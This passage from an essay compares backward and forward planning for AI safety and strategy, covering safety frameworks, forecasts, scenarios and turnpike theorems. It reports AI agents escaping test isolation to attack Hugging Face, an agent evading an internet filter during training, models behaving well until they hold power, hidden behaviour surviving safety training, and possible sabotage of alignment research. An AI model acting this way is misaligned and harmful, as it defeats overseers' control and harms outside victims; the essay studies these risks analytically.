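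The plan depends most on the fifth assumption, which they call approximate continuity. If abilities grow smoothly, researchers can test each safeguard on a model too weak to do much damage and discover their mistakes there. They need a method that will work for the next several increases in scale, after which they can reassess, whereas Orthogonal needs one that would work against any AI. Surprises are tolerable as long as they are not too large or frequent and don't affect many abilities at once.

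Shah and colleagues support this with a search through the history of technology, which found some leaps worth more than a century of earlier progress but suggested they are rare. They also cite attempts to predict AI test scores. Owen predicted scores on two broad collections of tests for models trained with ten times as much computing power, and was off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Models sometimes improve suddenly on single tasks, but they hardly ever go from guessing to scoring over 90 per cent in one step.

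Twenty points is a lot, since a model expected to succeed 60 per cent of the time might succeed 80 per cent. The averages are also more reassuring about some dangers than others. Shah and colleagues argue that a sudden improvement in one ability seldom matters much, because a model needs many abilities to carry out a harmful plan. That is a good answer if the model is acting alone, but a human criminal could supply whatever abilities it lacks, so a sudden improvement at finding flaws in software might be enough to make the plan work.

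The assumption also says nothing about how much time people will have. Abilities may grow smoothly with research effort while the effort itself explodes. Shah and colleagues discuss a simple model of this, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*:

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the one before. With a difference of 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling took a year, there would be infinitely many within eight years, so the model stops being realistic well before then. The evidence on the real values of λ and β is inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio of λ to β at 0.83 for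 computer chess, which implies a slowdown. Their central estimates were above 1 in several other fields, but were too uncertain to establish that the true ratios are.

A planner at DeepMind could therefore be right that AI progress is continuous and still have only days to study each new generation of systems. Shah and colleagues would respond by having AI do more of the safety research too.

One of Shah and colleagues' deferrals already looks out of date. They set aside "goal drift", in which a model changes its goals as it reasons and forms new concepts, partly because models were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles, as it reported in *Claude Opus 5*. Solving puzzles doesn't show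 that a model's goals drift, and Shah and colleagues had other reasons for waiting. But they wrote that developers should keep measuring how well models learn new skills, to notice when the risk becomes plausible, and anyone following that advice would now look at goal drift again.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies have turned the idea of preparing for the next ability into written policies. Under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff first work out how somebody could cause severe harm with a model. They identify an ability the attacker would need, build tests for it, and choose a score above which the company must add safeguards. They also forecast when a model will reach that score so the safeguards are ready in time.

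If a model is below the threshold, the company can argue that it couldn't cause severe harm even if someone tried to misuse it. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards work. Shah and colleagues would have a red team attack the safeguards with some unfair advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real criminal may put in far more effort than a tester.

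The first step, from a disaster to the abilities it requires, uses the same reasoning as a safety engineer's fault tree. After that, measurements determine what the company does and when. Thresholds are therefore useful to people who disagree about the future, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2047 can both accept a rule that applies whenever a model reaches the threshold.

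The time between thresholds can be short, though. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) placed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the next level, "Critical". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the company would let only a small group of testers use the model's full abilities. A company that started preparing for the second threshold only after reaching the first would have had about seven months.

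The strength of a threshold also depends on what a developer must do after crossing it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for this change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may do the work instead. But people outside the company can rely much less on a rule that depends on what competitors are doing.

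### Research that extends what works

Individual researchers can also plan forward. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Ethan Perez describes two ways he chooses projects at Anthropic. He can start from a problem and look for a way to solve it, or he can take a technique that is giving interesting results, push it further, and work out along the way what it might be good for. He calls the second approach "forward-chaining" and thinks many alignment researchers underrate it.

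In one project he wanted to test whether models say that they seek power. He wrote some questions himself and paid a firm to write more, but each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would try getting a language model to write the questions instead, and by the end of the weekend he had hundreds of working tests. Another time, he was looking for questions too hard for people to answer. A colleague suggested generating them with a model, and the project eventually became a study of using one language model to find another's faults.

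Perez is wary of experiments that take longer than a day, and thinks a researcher who starts one in the evening should have an answer the next morning. Quick experiments make low odds of success acceptable. If each idea has a one in twenty chance of succeeding and takes two days to try, a researcher who tries twenty in eight working weeks has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. To match that, someone who spent the eight weeks reading would have to find a project with about the same chance of success.

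A reader objected that this is likely to produce mediocre projects. People who pursue whatever is easy and widely discussed will publish steadily, but someone else would probably have done the same work anyway. If so, the only value of a success is that the result came a few months earlier.

Perez accepts that his advice suits only some researchers. He thinks promising lines of work exist but too few people are pursuing them, so doing them faster is valuable. Someone who thinks the field lacks good ideas should choose differently. The real disagreement seems to be about whether the field has good ideas, and it explains why Wentworth, who doubts that the field is asking the right questions, plans backward from a theory he doesn't yet have.

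Perez's best-known project showed that standard safety training can fail to remove bad behaviour hidden in a model. The project didn't come purely from forward-chaining. The team chose that demonstration partly because Evan Hubinger had spent a week thinking about which failures were worth demonstrating. Perez expects researchers to have less freedom as models improve. When a new model appears, there are many easy discoveries to make, and he encourages people to play with it. But once a company has to solve a problem before it can safely build the next model, the order of the work matters, and researchers have to start from the problem.

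### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, proposed thinking about transformative AI through "nearcasting", which means assuming that somebody develops it soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asking what the people involved should do. Nearcasters don't have to believe that it will come soon. The assumption lets them reason about companies and training methods they can examine, so they have to invent much less than if they described a distant future.

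Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that is about to finish such a system. If Magma leaves it unused, a less careful company may release a dangerous one. If Magma uses it freely and the system's goals are bad, the system may take control. Magma therefore has to decide which jobs to give the system and how to check it first.

Suppose Magma trains its AI as companies trained chatbots at the time, first to predict text from the internet and then on people's ratings of its answers. The raters may lack information that the AI has, in which case it learns to give answers that only look good. Other AI systems could help them judge. The AI may also behave well only until it has power. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him. Lear could have announced the handover, secretly kept control for another week,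 and watched what they did. Magma could similarly stage false opportunities for the AI to seize control, but the test works only if the AI can't distinguish them from real ones.

A nearcast begins with a future event, which need not be one that anybody wants, but nearly everything else in it comes from the present, so it goes out of date. One written in 2022 described chatbots, and someone doing the exercise in 2026 has to allow for agents that write software and break into computers. A nearcast can also make a bad situation seem normal. It may contain good advice for Magma about surviving a race while distracting everyone from how to avoid one.

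### Forecasts and scenarios

Magma's managers would plan better if they knew how much time they had. Forecasters try to estimate this by extending trends, and some turn the result into a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known one, *AI 2027*, and most of them later wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*. They wrote *AI 2027* without an ending in mind, describing events up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on to the end. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. When the story ended badly, they added a second branch from much the same starting point to show how it might go better. They aimed for accuracy and said they weren't recommending anything.

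In "AI 2027", AI automates programming early in 2027 and surpasses people at everything by the end of the year. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They trusted their forecast much more up to the end of 2026, because until then they could largely extend straight-line trends. After that, AI would speed up AI research, and they thought events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

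Dates and numbers make a scenario easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimates that measurable progress went at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on average. Results varied widely between measures. AI Futures Project had expected the best score on one programming test to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but it reached 74.5, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

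The result also depends on how one averages. The mean is 75 per cent if every numerical prediction counts equally, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category to keep it from dominating. They graded their own predictions and admitted that some of the descriptions they marked as correct had been easy, because they were already true on the day of publication. They also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but its lead turned out to be two months at most.

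At 65 per cent of the original pace, the rapid development that the story puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power slows. The forecasters soon moved their dates again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. By November, after an outside study of Anthropic, the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all thought that AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down.

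The forecasters published their reasons and revised their forecasts in both directions as evidence came in, which is how forward planning should work. But the revisions were much harder on anyone who relied on the forecasts. An official who read the grading early in the year and began a three-year programme would have learned before Christmas that the programme might finish too late. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November forecast goes too far. He sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if everything takes longer.

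The British government tries not to depend on a date. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes five futures for officials to test their policies against.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of mental tasks | Few people adopt it, and security measures contain most harm |
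| Open Frontier | Outperform people at a minority of mental tasks | Many people adopt it, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most mental tasks | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | Match most people at most mental tasks | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all mental tasks | Countries race, and misaligned systems pose severe risks |

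To build the original set in 2023, the office and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes. That made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for five. For the new edition, the office made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do, because officials want to see what difference a policy would make. They might, for example, propose a tax on the profits of AI companies in Britain to support people who lose their jobs. The tax would raise little in Slow Burn, but few people would need the money, whereas in Transformation Economy a great many people would need it and most of the profits would be abroad. Officials who considered only one scenario might not notice that the tax could fail when it was most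 needed.

The office gives no probabilities for the five futures, so a policy that works in four of them may still fail in the most likely one. None of the scenarios is a goal, so they can help an official work out how to cope with each future but not which one to pursue.

### The pauses of 2026

A forward planner expects some safeguards to fail, whatever the forecasts, and plans to repair them afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 AI agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an independent AI evaluator. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the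 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers break-ins during badly configured tests dating back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

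These reactions ended some dangerous activity and gave engineers time for repairs, but they didn't prevent the next incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI's large run resumed, one of its agents got around a filter on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then suspended much more of its work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The second response was broader than the first, which suggests the company had learned something, although in August it had assumed it was safe to continue.

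The companies could react only because somebody noticed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could trace it to its own agents, and managers already had the authority to stop expensive work and were willing to use it. Most importantly, the victims could recover. Shah and colleagues had given stronger sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run models, as an example of what to build before models can escape. The incidents support that advice, but they also show how easily a company can believe that its sandbox is already strong enough.

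### When progress speeds up

A pause gives safety researchers an advantage only if progress doesn't make up the lost time straight away. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to unpublished results and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

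If both numbers are right, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the most aggressive model that Lifland and colleagues used had put the chance of a speedup this large by November at less than 4 per cent. They calculate that the real speedup is now five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*.

For a forward planner, this shortens every deadline. If engineers need six months to develop a safeguard, models now improve in that time by about as much as they used to in a year. METR's result doesn't prove that Anthropic's pauses in training were useless, because weeks of paused training would hardly show in an average over a year, but it does make brief pauses look small beside the trend. While METR was still working, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him,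 but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed.

Anthropic's scaling policy is also supposed to respond to the speed of research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood. If Cotra is right, a company can pass a threshold before telling anyone, because it has to infer the pace of its research from incomplete evidence.

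Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, arguing that it would help others go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to employees' estimates that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because people answered quickly and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

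The study also gives some evidence on DeepMind's hope that AI will speed up safety research. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and METR concluded that it could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help safety research about as much as other AI research for now, because both involve jobs such as programming experiments and preparing data. Safety research would then stop falling further behind, but it wouldn't catch up. Even that forecast may be too hopeful if AI improves fastest at work that people can easily check. Programmers can test code by running it, but an argument that a future AI will be safe may contain a mistake that nobody finds in time. Shah and colleagues also warn that a misaligned model used to help align its successor could sabotage the research in ways that are hard to detect.

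### Backward and forward planning compared

Most real plans mix the two methods. The table describes each in its pure form.

| | Backward planning | Forward planning |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner holds fixed | A desired end state | Present systems, trends and abilities |
| What she infers | The preconditions, back to an action available now | The next abilities and dangers, and the safeguards they call for |
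| Evidence she uses | Causal arguments, historical parallels and feasibility studies | Experiments, test scores, incidents and recent trends |
| Typical failure | She works for years towards an end state that is mistaken or out of reach | She reacts too late, or improves what is easy to improve and neglects what takes longest |
| Time scale it suits | Decades, or any goal that needs long preparation | Months to about five years, while mistakes are still reversible |

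## Whether a distant end can guide present choices

A planner who works back from 2060 assumes that an end state decades away can help her decide what to do this year. Critics doubt this for four main reasons: long chains of reasoning easily go wrong, people understand nearby improvements better than distant ideals, later researchers will be better equipped to think about the later future, and the best first steps may be the same whatever the end state. The main counterargument is that some early choices determine which end states remain reachable.

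### Long chains and general advantage

Hardly anyone objects to backchaining for short projects. A team that wants support for its project needs a presentation, which requires slides, which require figures, so the team collects the figures first. Critics object to using the same method for distant goals.

1. The further away a goal is, the more links the chain has, and the more unknown factors can break one of them.
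2. People who have worked out a chain tend to overcommit to it and neglect other routes.
3. They could build up general advantage instead, meaning resources and positions that help on many routes.
4. They should therefore build general advantage while the goal is distant, and reason backward only once it is close.

Chess players do roughly this. They win material, protect their king and put their pieces on good squares, and they plan for a particular ending once they are ahead. They don't choose an opening by working back from a specific checkmate, such as one with a king and rook against a lone king at the left-hand edge of the board, because the chain would run through dozens of moves, half of them the opponent's.

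A more serious example is the Japanese navy in the Second World War. Its strategists expected a war with the United States to be decided by one battle between the fleets, as the war with Russia had been at Tsushima in 1905. They worked back from that battle to decide what kinds of ships Japan should build. The navy used its submarines mainly to wear down the American fleet before the battle, and neglected both attacks on American merchant shipping and the defence of its own. The Americans had begun with similar ideas, but their losses at Pearl Harbor forced them to find another strategy. They advanced from island to island, gaining a little each time, and fought battles when it suited them.

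The Japanese did neglect other routes, so their case supports the claim about overcommitment. It is weaker evidence that planning backward lost them the war, because the United States could build far more ships than Japan whatever either navy planned.

Defenders of backchaining reply that chess is unusual. They argue that the difficulty of working backward depends more on how many situations could come just before the goal than on how far away the goal is. A chess game can end in an enormous number of checkmates, and each can arise from many positions, so working back from all of them is hopeless. Japan wanted to stop the Western powers from breaking up its empire, and it had perhaps four ways to do that: diplomacy, a threat that deterred them, an army that could repel any attack, or control of the sea. That is few enough for a planner to consider one at a time. Given America's industrial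 strength, a decisive battle may even have been Japan's only real chance.

If that is right, the navy's mistake came after it chose a route, when it stopped asking how the route could fail. Someone working backward from a Japanese defeat would soon have thought of the ships that carried the country's oil. Even in chess, knowing about endings affects earlier moves. A player who knows that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king will avoid exchanges that leave her with only those pieces.

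Planners can also keep their chains short by working on several time scales at once. A founder who wants to sell her software company for a certain sum works back from the sale to the next big step, releasing a new version. She works back from the release to fixing a particular bug, and from the bug to adding a few lines of code that record what the program is doing. She doesn't plan next year's version in detail. Only her roughest chain reaches the sale, and she can easily revise it.

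The Tet Offensive shows that judging moves by general advantage can also mislead. In January 1968, North Vietnam and its allies attacked cities across South Vietnam and suffered a military defeat. The attack was a mistake by ordinary measures of advantage, but it helped turn the American public against the war, which the North eventually won. If American officers had asked how the South could still lose, they might have noticed that discouraging voters at home was one of the few ways left. But the North's leaders had mainly hoped for an uprising in the South, which never came. So although Tet is good evidence that people misjudge what counts as an advantage, it does little to show that planning backward would have corrected them.

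When applied to AI, the critics' argument is weakest in assuming that people can recognise an advantage. Chess players know that an extra rook helps because people have played millions of games, but nobody has seen a transition to superintelligence. A lead over competitors looks like a general advantage for a careful AI company, which could then slow down when necessary, but the company may have to speed up the race to get that lead. To judge whether the lead is worth having, its managers need some idea of what they would use it for, which requires them to at least partly specify an end state.

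The two approaches can also correct each other. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, suggests listing the actions available to governments and AI companies, as a complement to reasoning back from goals. A government can fund research, nationalise a company or make a treaty, and a company can merge with a rival or open itself to an outside auditor. Someone who starts from such a list may notice a useful action that she would have missed by reasoning back from a goal, perhaps one that a government would gladly take but hadn't thought of.

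### Knowing the neighbourhood better than the ideal

Popper's case for piecemeal engineering, which MacAskill rejects, depends on how people learn. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasted reformers who work from a blueprint of the ideal society with reformers who look for the worst present evils and fight those. Reformers who change one institution at a time can see what each change did, but if they change a hundred at once, they can't tell which change caused the trouble. An ideal society also takes longer than a lifetime to build, and the next generation may not want it, in which case everybody's sacrifices were for nothing. Many people will complain in the meantime, and reformers determined to finish will be tempted to silence them. If they do, they will miss complaints that could have revealed a mistake.

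Popper was thinking of revolutions, but the American political scientist Charles Lindblom found a similar problem in routine policymaking. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then compare all possible policies, including abolishing markets and abolishing all public controls. Or he could aim to keep prices level, perhaps while also considering employment, and ignore most other values for now.

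Lindblom called the complete method the "root" method and the modest one the "branch" method, or muddling through. An official who muddles through compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to return to the problem soon. Lindblom thought that people can use the root method only on very simple problems. Computers have since made some comparisons easier, but they don't settle how to weigh employment against savings. Lindblom also thought that people often discover what they value only when they have to choose between actual policies, which is a problem for anyone who wants to fix the end state first.

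In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus turned this into an argument against ideals in general, which goes roughly as follows.

1. People can judge societies similar to their own fairly well, and very different societies badly.
2. Institutions affect one another, so a society can become worse for a while as it moves towards something better.
3. The best nearby reform may therefore lead away from the ideal.
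4. When it does, people have to choose between an improvement they understand and an ideal they don't.

If every step towards the ideal were also an improvement, people could just keep making improvements and wouldn't need the ideal. The ideal gives separate guidance only when following it means passing up an improvement, which is also when people most need to be right about the ideal.

Suppose a society scores 50 out of 100, and one reform would certainly raise it to 55. Moving towards the ideal would lower the score to 40 at first, and the society would stay at 40 if the ideal turned out to be mistaken or out of reach. If the ideal is worth 100 and only the final score matters, the society should pursue it when the chance of success is above 25 per cent. People who know little about the ideal can't apply this threshold, because they can't tell whether their chance is 5 per cent or 50.

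A. John Simmons, another philosopher, had already replied to this argument in "Ideal and Nonideal Theory" (2010). Climbers who always go uphill may end up on a minor peak, with the highest mountain across a valley. To decide whether a step uphill is worth taking, they need to know whether it helps or hinders the rest of the climb. Similarly, putting all advanced AI in a single government project might be an improvement now, but it would hinder progress toward the distant end if nobody could undo the decision later.

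Citizens often find muddling through sluggish, as Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* notes, although Lindblom considered it efficient because officials compare only practical options. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, raised a deeper problem in 1964, arguing that small changes are enough only if present policies are mostly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. An official in charge of AI can't count on any of these conditions for long.

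Like all forward planning, Popper's method also works only if no mistake is fatal. But he would have accepted much of the backward planning in AI safety. Preventing human extinction is a fight against an evil, and people can agree to it without a blueprint for the society that survives. His argument counts mainly against planners with a detailed utopia in mind.

#### Directions without a destination

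A planner might hope to use foresight about the distant future without committing to an ideal end state. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to do this with what they call a vector field, a mathematical term for an assignment of an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is someone's present view of what policy should be, and the arrow shows how that view should change if superintelligence is coming. They don't argue for any particular morality or political programme.

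They use *X* for the emphasis a person thinks governments should now give to some goal, such as economic equality, and *Y* for the special circumstances of a world with superintelligence. In those circumstances, the person should give the goal an emphasis of *f*ʏ(*X*). The simplest *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a libertarian puts equality at 1 and a socialist puts it at 7. If superintelligence is a reason to add 2, the two should move to 3 and 9. They would still disagree, but each would have learned something without adopting the other's politics.

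The arrow changes what each person should aim for, which differs from making small improvements to the status quo. If existing policy is at 5, the libertarian whose aim has moved from 1 to 3 still wants less emphasis on equality than there is now. A government therefore can't use the arrow to choose which reform to pass until somebody decides whose aims count.

Some of the recommendations are plausible from almost any starting point. More people should work on making AI safe, because the risk of destruction is unusually high. Governments should get better at cooperating, because a race could lead developers to skip precautions. Other recommendations conflict. Superintelligence might allow people to live far longer, which gives anyone who cares a great deal about the survival of people now alive a reason to hurry, but the danger is a reason to go slowly. Bostrom and colleagues also mention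 letting a single actor become strong enough to stabilise the world, as one way to prevent a catastrophic failure of cooperation. Someone who fears autocracy would want to prevent any single actor from becoming that strong.

*Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* criticizes the paper for not making clear how many of the important considerations it covers. If some arrows are missing, even a long list of them could point in the wrong direction overall. The method also still requires thinking about the distant future, since every arrow depends on a description of a world with superintelligence. But it removes the need to agree on what that world should finally be like, which was the part of backward planning that Popper and Gaus objected to most.

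### Leaving the question to later people

Some researchers in AI strategy would postpone many questions about the later future on grounds of efficiency. Their argument has four steps.

1. People who study AI strategy have far more questions than they can answer now.
2. AI will greatly increase the capacity for such research before many of the answers are needed.
3. Work done today on a question that later gets a hundred times as much attention will add very little.
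4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on what people must decide before that increase arrives.

Supporters of this view guess that research capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of one and a half to fifteen years. Until then, they would put off the question of how to divide up galaxies, along with most work on law for superintelligent agents and on coups that only very strong AI would make possible. They would ask now which checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads, which jobs people should automate first, and which early actions will be hard to reverse. They point out that someone living before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have expected people to think much more about space before anyone went to the moon.

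They still look ahead, but only to roughly the time when the world economy has grown a hundredfold. Working back from a later state could help in principle, but they doubt that it helps in practice, because the planner would have to reason across several eras, each with a vast range of options.

Ord, one of the philosophers behind the long reflection, accepts the logic but thinks its effect is smaller than it seems. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on some question, leaving today's work with 1 per cent of its value. If that help never arrives, today's work keeps its full value. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about half of what it would be if no help were ever coming. At a 90 per cent chance of help, it falls to about 11 per cent. The best project on one topic is quite often more than twice as valuable as the best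 project on another, so an even chance that someone else will answer a question later isn't enough reason to drop it.

Ord also considered how a whole field should divide its effort. If the value of an extra hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it, the field should scale its effort on each topic by the chance that AI will never take over the work. Suppose three topics are equally important. If the field spends ten years on one that AI will certainly not take over, it should spend five on one that AI has an even chance of taking over, and still spend one on a topic where that chance is 90 per cent.

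Supporters of deferral accept this arithmetic but dispute how to use it. They say a researcher whose work matters only if AI help fails to arrive should plan explicitly for a world without it, which would probably be worse in other ways too. They also think she should ask whether she could make the help more likely. For many questions, they think it is reasonable to put the chance of AI help arriving above 90 per cent, because a technological boom would make the work so easy that somebody would surely do it.

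Ord finds it hard to be that confident. The people who need the analysis may not have access to the best AI. They may also need the analysis earlier than they expect, because ideas take time to gain acceptance. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

Some preparation is practical work rather than thinking. Networks for detecting new diseases and coalitions of governments take years to build. Even where deferring a question makes sense, early work on it can teach people to recognise a good answer from an AI.

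Stein-Perlman gives a more modest reason to put the nearer future first. People who focus on the possibility that human-level AI arrives in 2030 can postpone some of the preparation for a 2040 arrival, because they or their successors will have ten more years if it doesn't arrive in 2030. Preparation for a 2030 arrival has to be done before then. This is a good reason to give early dates extra weight, but it fails for any task that takes longer than ten years.

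### When the destination hardly matters

Economists have a mathematical version of the idea that early steps needn't depend on the end. In *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied a country that wants as much as possible of certain goods at some future date. They found that over a long enough period, the best plan first moves the economy towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, keeps it near that mix most of the time, and turns towards the desired goods only near the end. They compared this to a long drive in America, where the driver takes the turnpike, a fast toll road, wherever she is going, and leaves it close to her destination. Economists have since proved many similar results, called turnpike theorems.

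A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A company works most efficiently with 100 employees. Each year it loses an amount equal to the square of the difference from 100, and hiring or dismissing people costs twice the square of the change. It now has 60 employees, and in year *T* it must have either 200 or 300. If *x*ₜ is the difference from 100 in year *t*, the company minimises

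Σ [*x*ₜ² + 2(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁)²]

The cheapest plan satisfies *x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₊₁ = 2.5*x*ₜ in every year between the first and the last. The solutions of this equation are combinations of 2ᵗ and 2⁻ᵗ, so the final target's influence on a decision roughly halves with each additional year between them. With ten years to go, the company should increase its staff from 60 to about 80 in the first year whether its target is 200 or 300, because the two plans differ in that year by only about 0.15 of an employee. The first-year difference would be almost 5 employees if the deadline were five years away, and about 0.00014 if it were twenty. In the year before the deadline, the company should have about 150 employees if the target is 200, and about 200 if it is 300.

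Even if the company cared a great deal about hitting the right target, its first-year plan would hardly change. So a distant end state can matter more than anything else and still give almost no guidance on what to do today. If AI were like this, everyone could work on the same general capacities now and argue about the end state in a few decades.

Turnpike theorems hold only under certain conditions, which vary from one theorem to another. The usual ones are these.

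1. The period is long compared with the time it takes to reach the turnpike and leave it again.
2. The possibilities and the planner's preferences stay the same from year to year, or change in a regular way.
3. There is a single best steady path. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, since each extra unit of effort then adds less than the one before.
4. The planner can reach the turnpike from where she starts, and can reach the end state from the turnpike.
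5. She doesn't discount the future too heavily. Otherwise the best plan may run in cycles or do something stranger.

Nearly all of these conditions are doubtful when planning for AI. The planning period may be short, and new systems change what is possible every few months. AI that speeds up AI research could also produce increasing returns. In 1978 the economist A. K. Skiba showed that an economy in which returns first increase and then diminish can have two long-run outcomes, growth or decline. The better one to aim for depends on where the economy starts, and near the threshold between them, a small difference in starting point can change which is better.

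The fourth condition seems the most important. A driver who can leave the turnpike at any exit loses little by deciding late. But if a bridge will close behind her, she has to know which side of the river she wants to be on before she crosses.

### Choices that close off later ends

MacAskill argues for looking far ahead because some events can connect present actions to the distant future, and several may happen this century. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers the objection that the effects of present actions, apart from human extinction, will "wash out" over time. An event avoids this objection only if it could easily have gone another way, its effects last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and those effects change how good people should expect the future to be.

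Little in history seems to have lasted like that, but MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, or had their plans upset by inventions, disasters, rebels and foreign rivals. Advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

A power that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI that understands the constitution and has no goal except enforcing it. It could give that AI control of a robot police force and army that also obey the constitution, and store copies of the AI in so many places that nobody could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, it could reload the original from time to time to check that they hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the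 ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court has a case. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify what the other's AIs were trying to do.

Power and values could also become entrenched without a world government. People who live indefinitely could hold on to both. Parents and companies could design new minds that agree with them, which would stop morality from gradually changing between generations. A zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first may keep it for good, so the rule for allocating them would determine who is powerful for a very long time.

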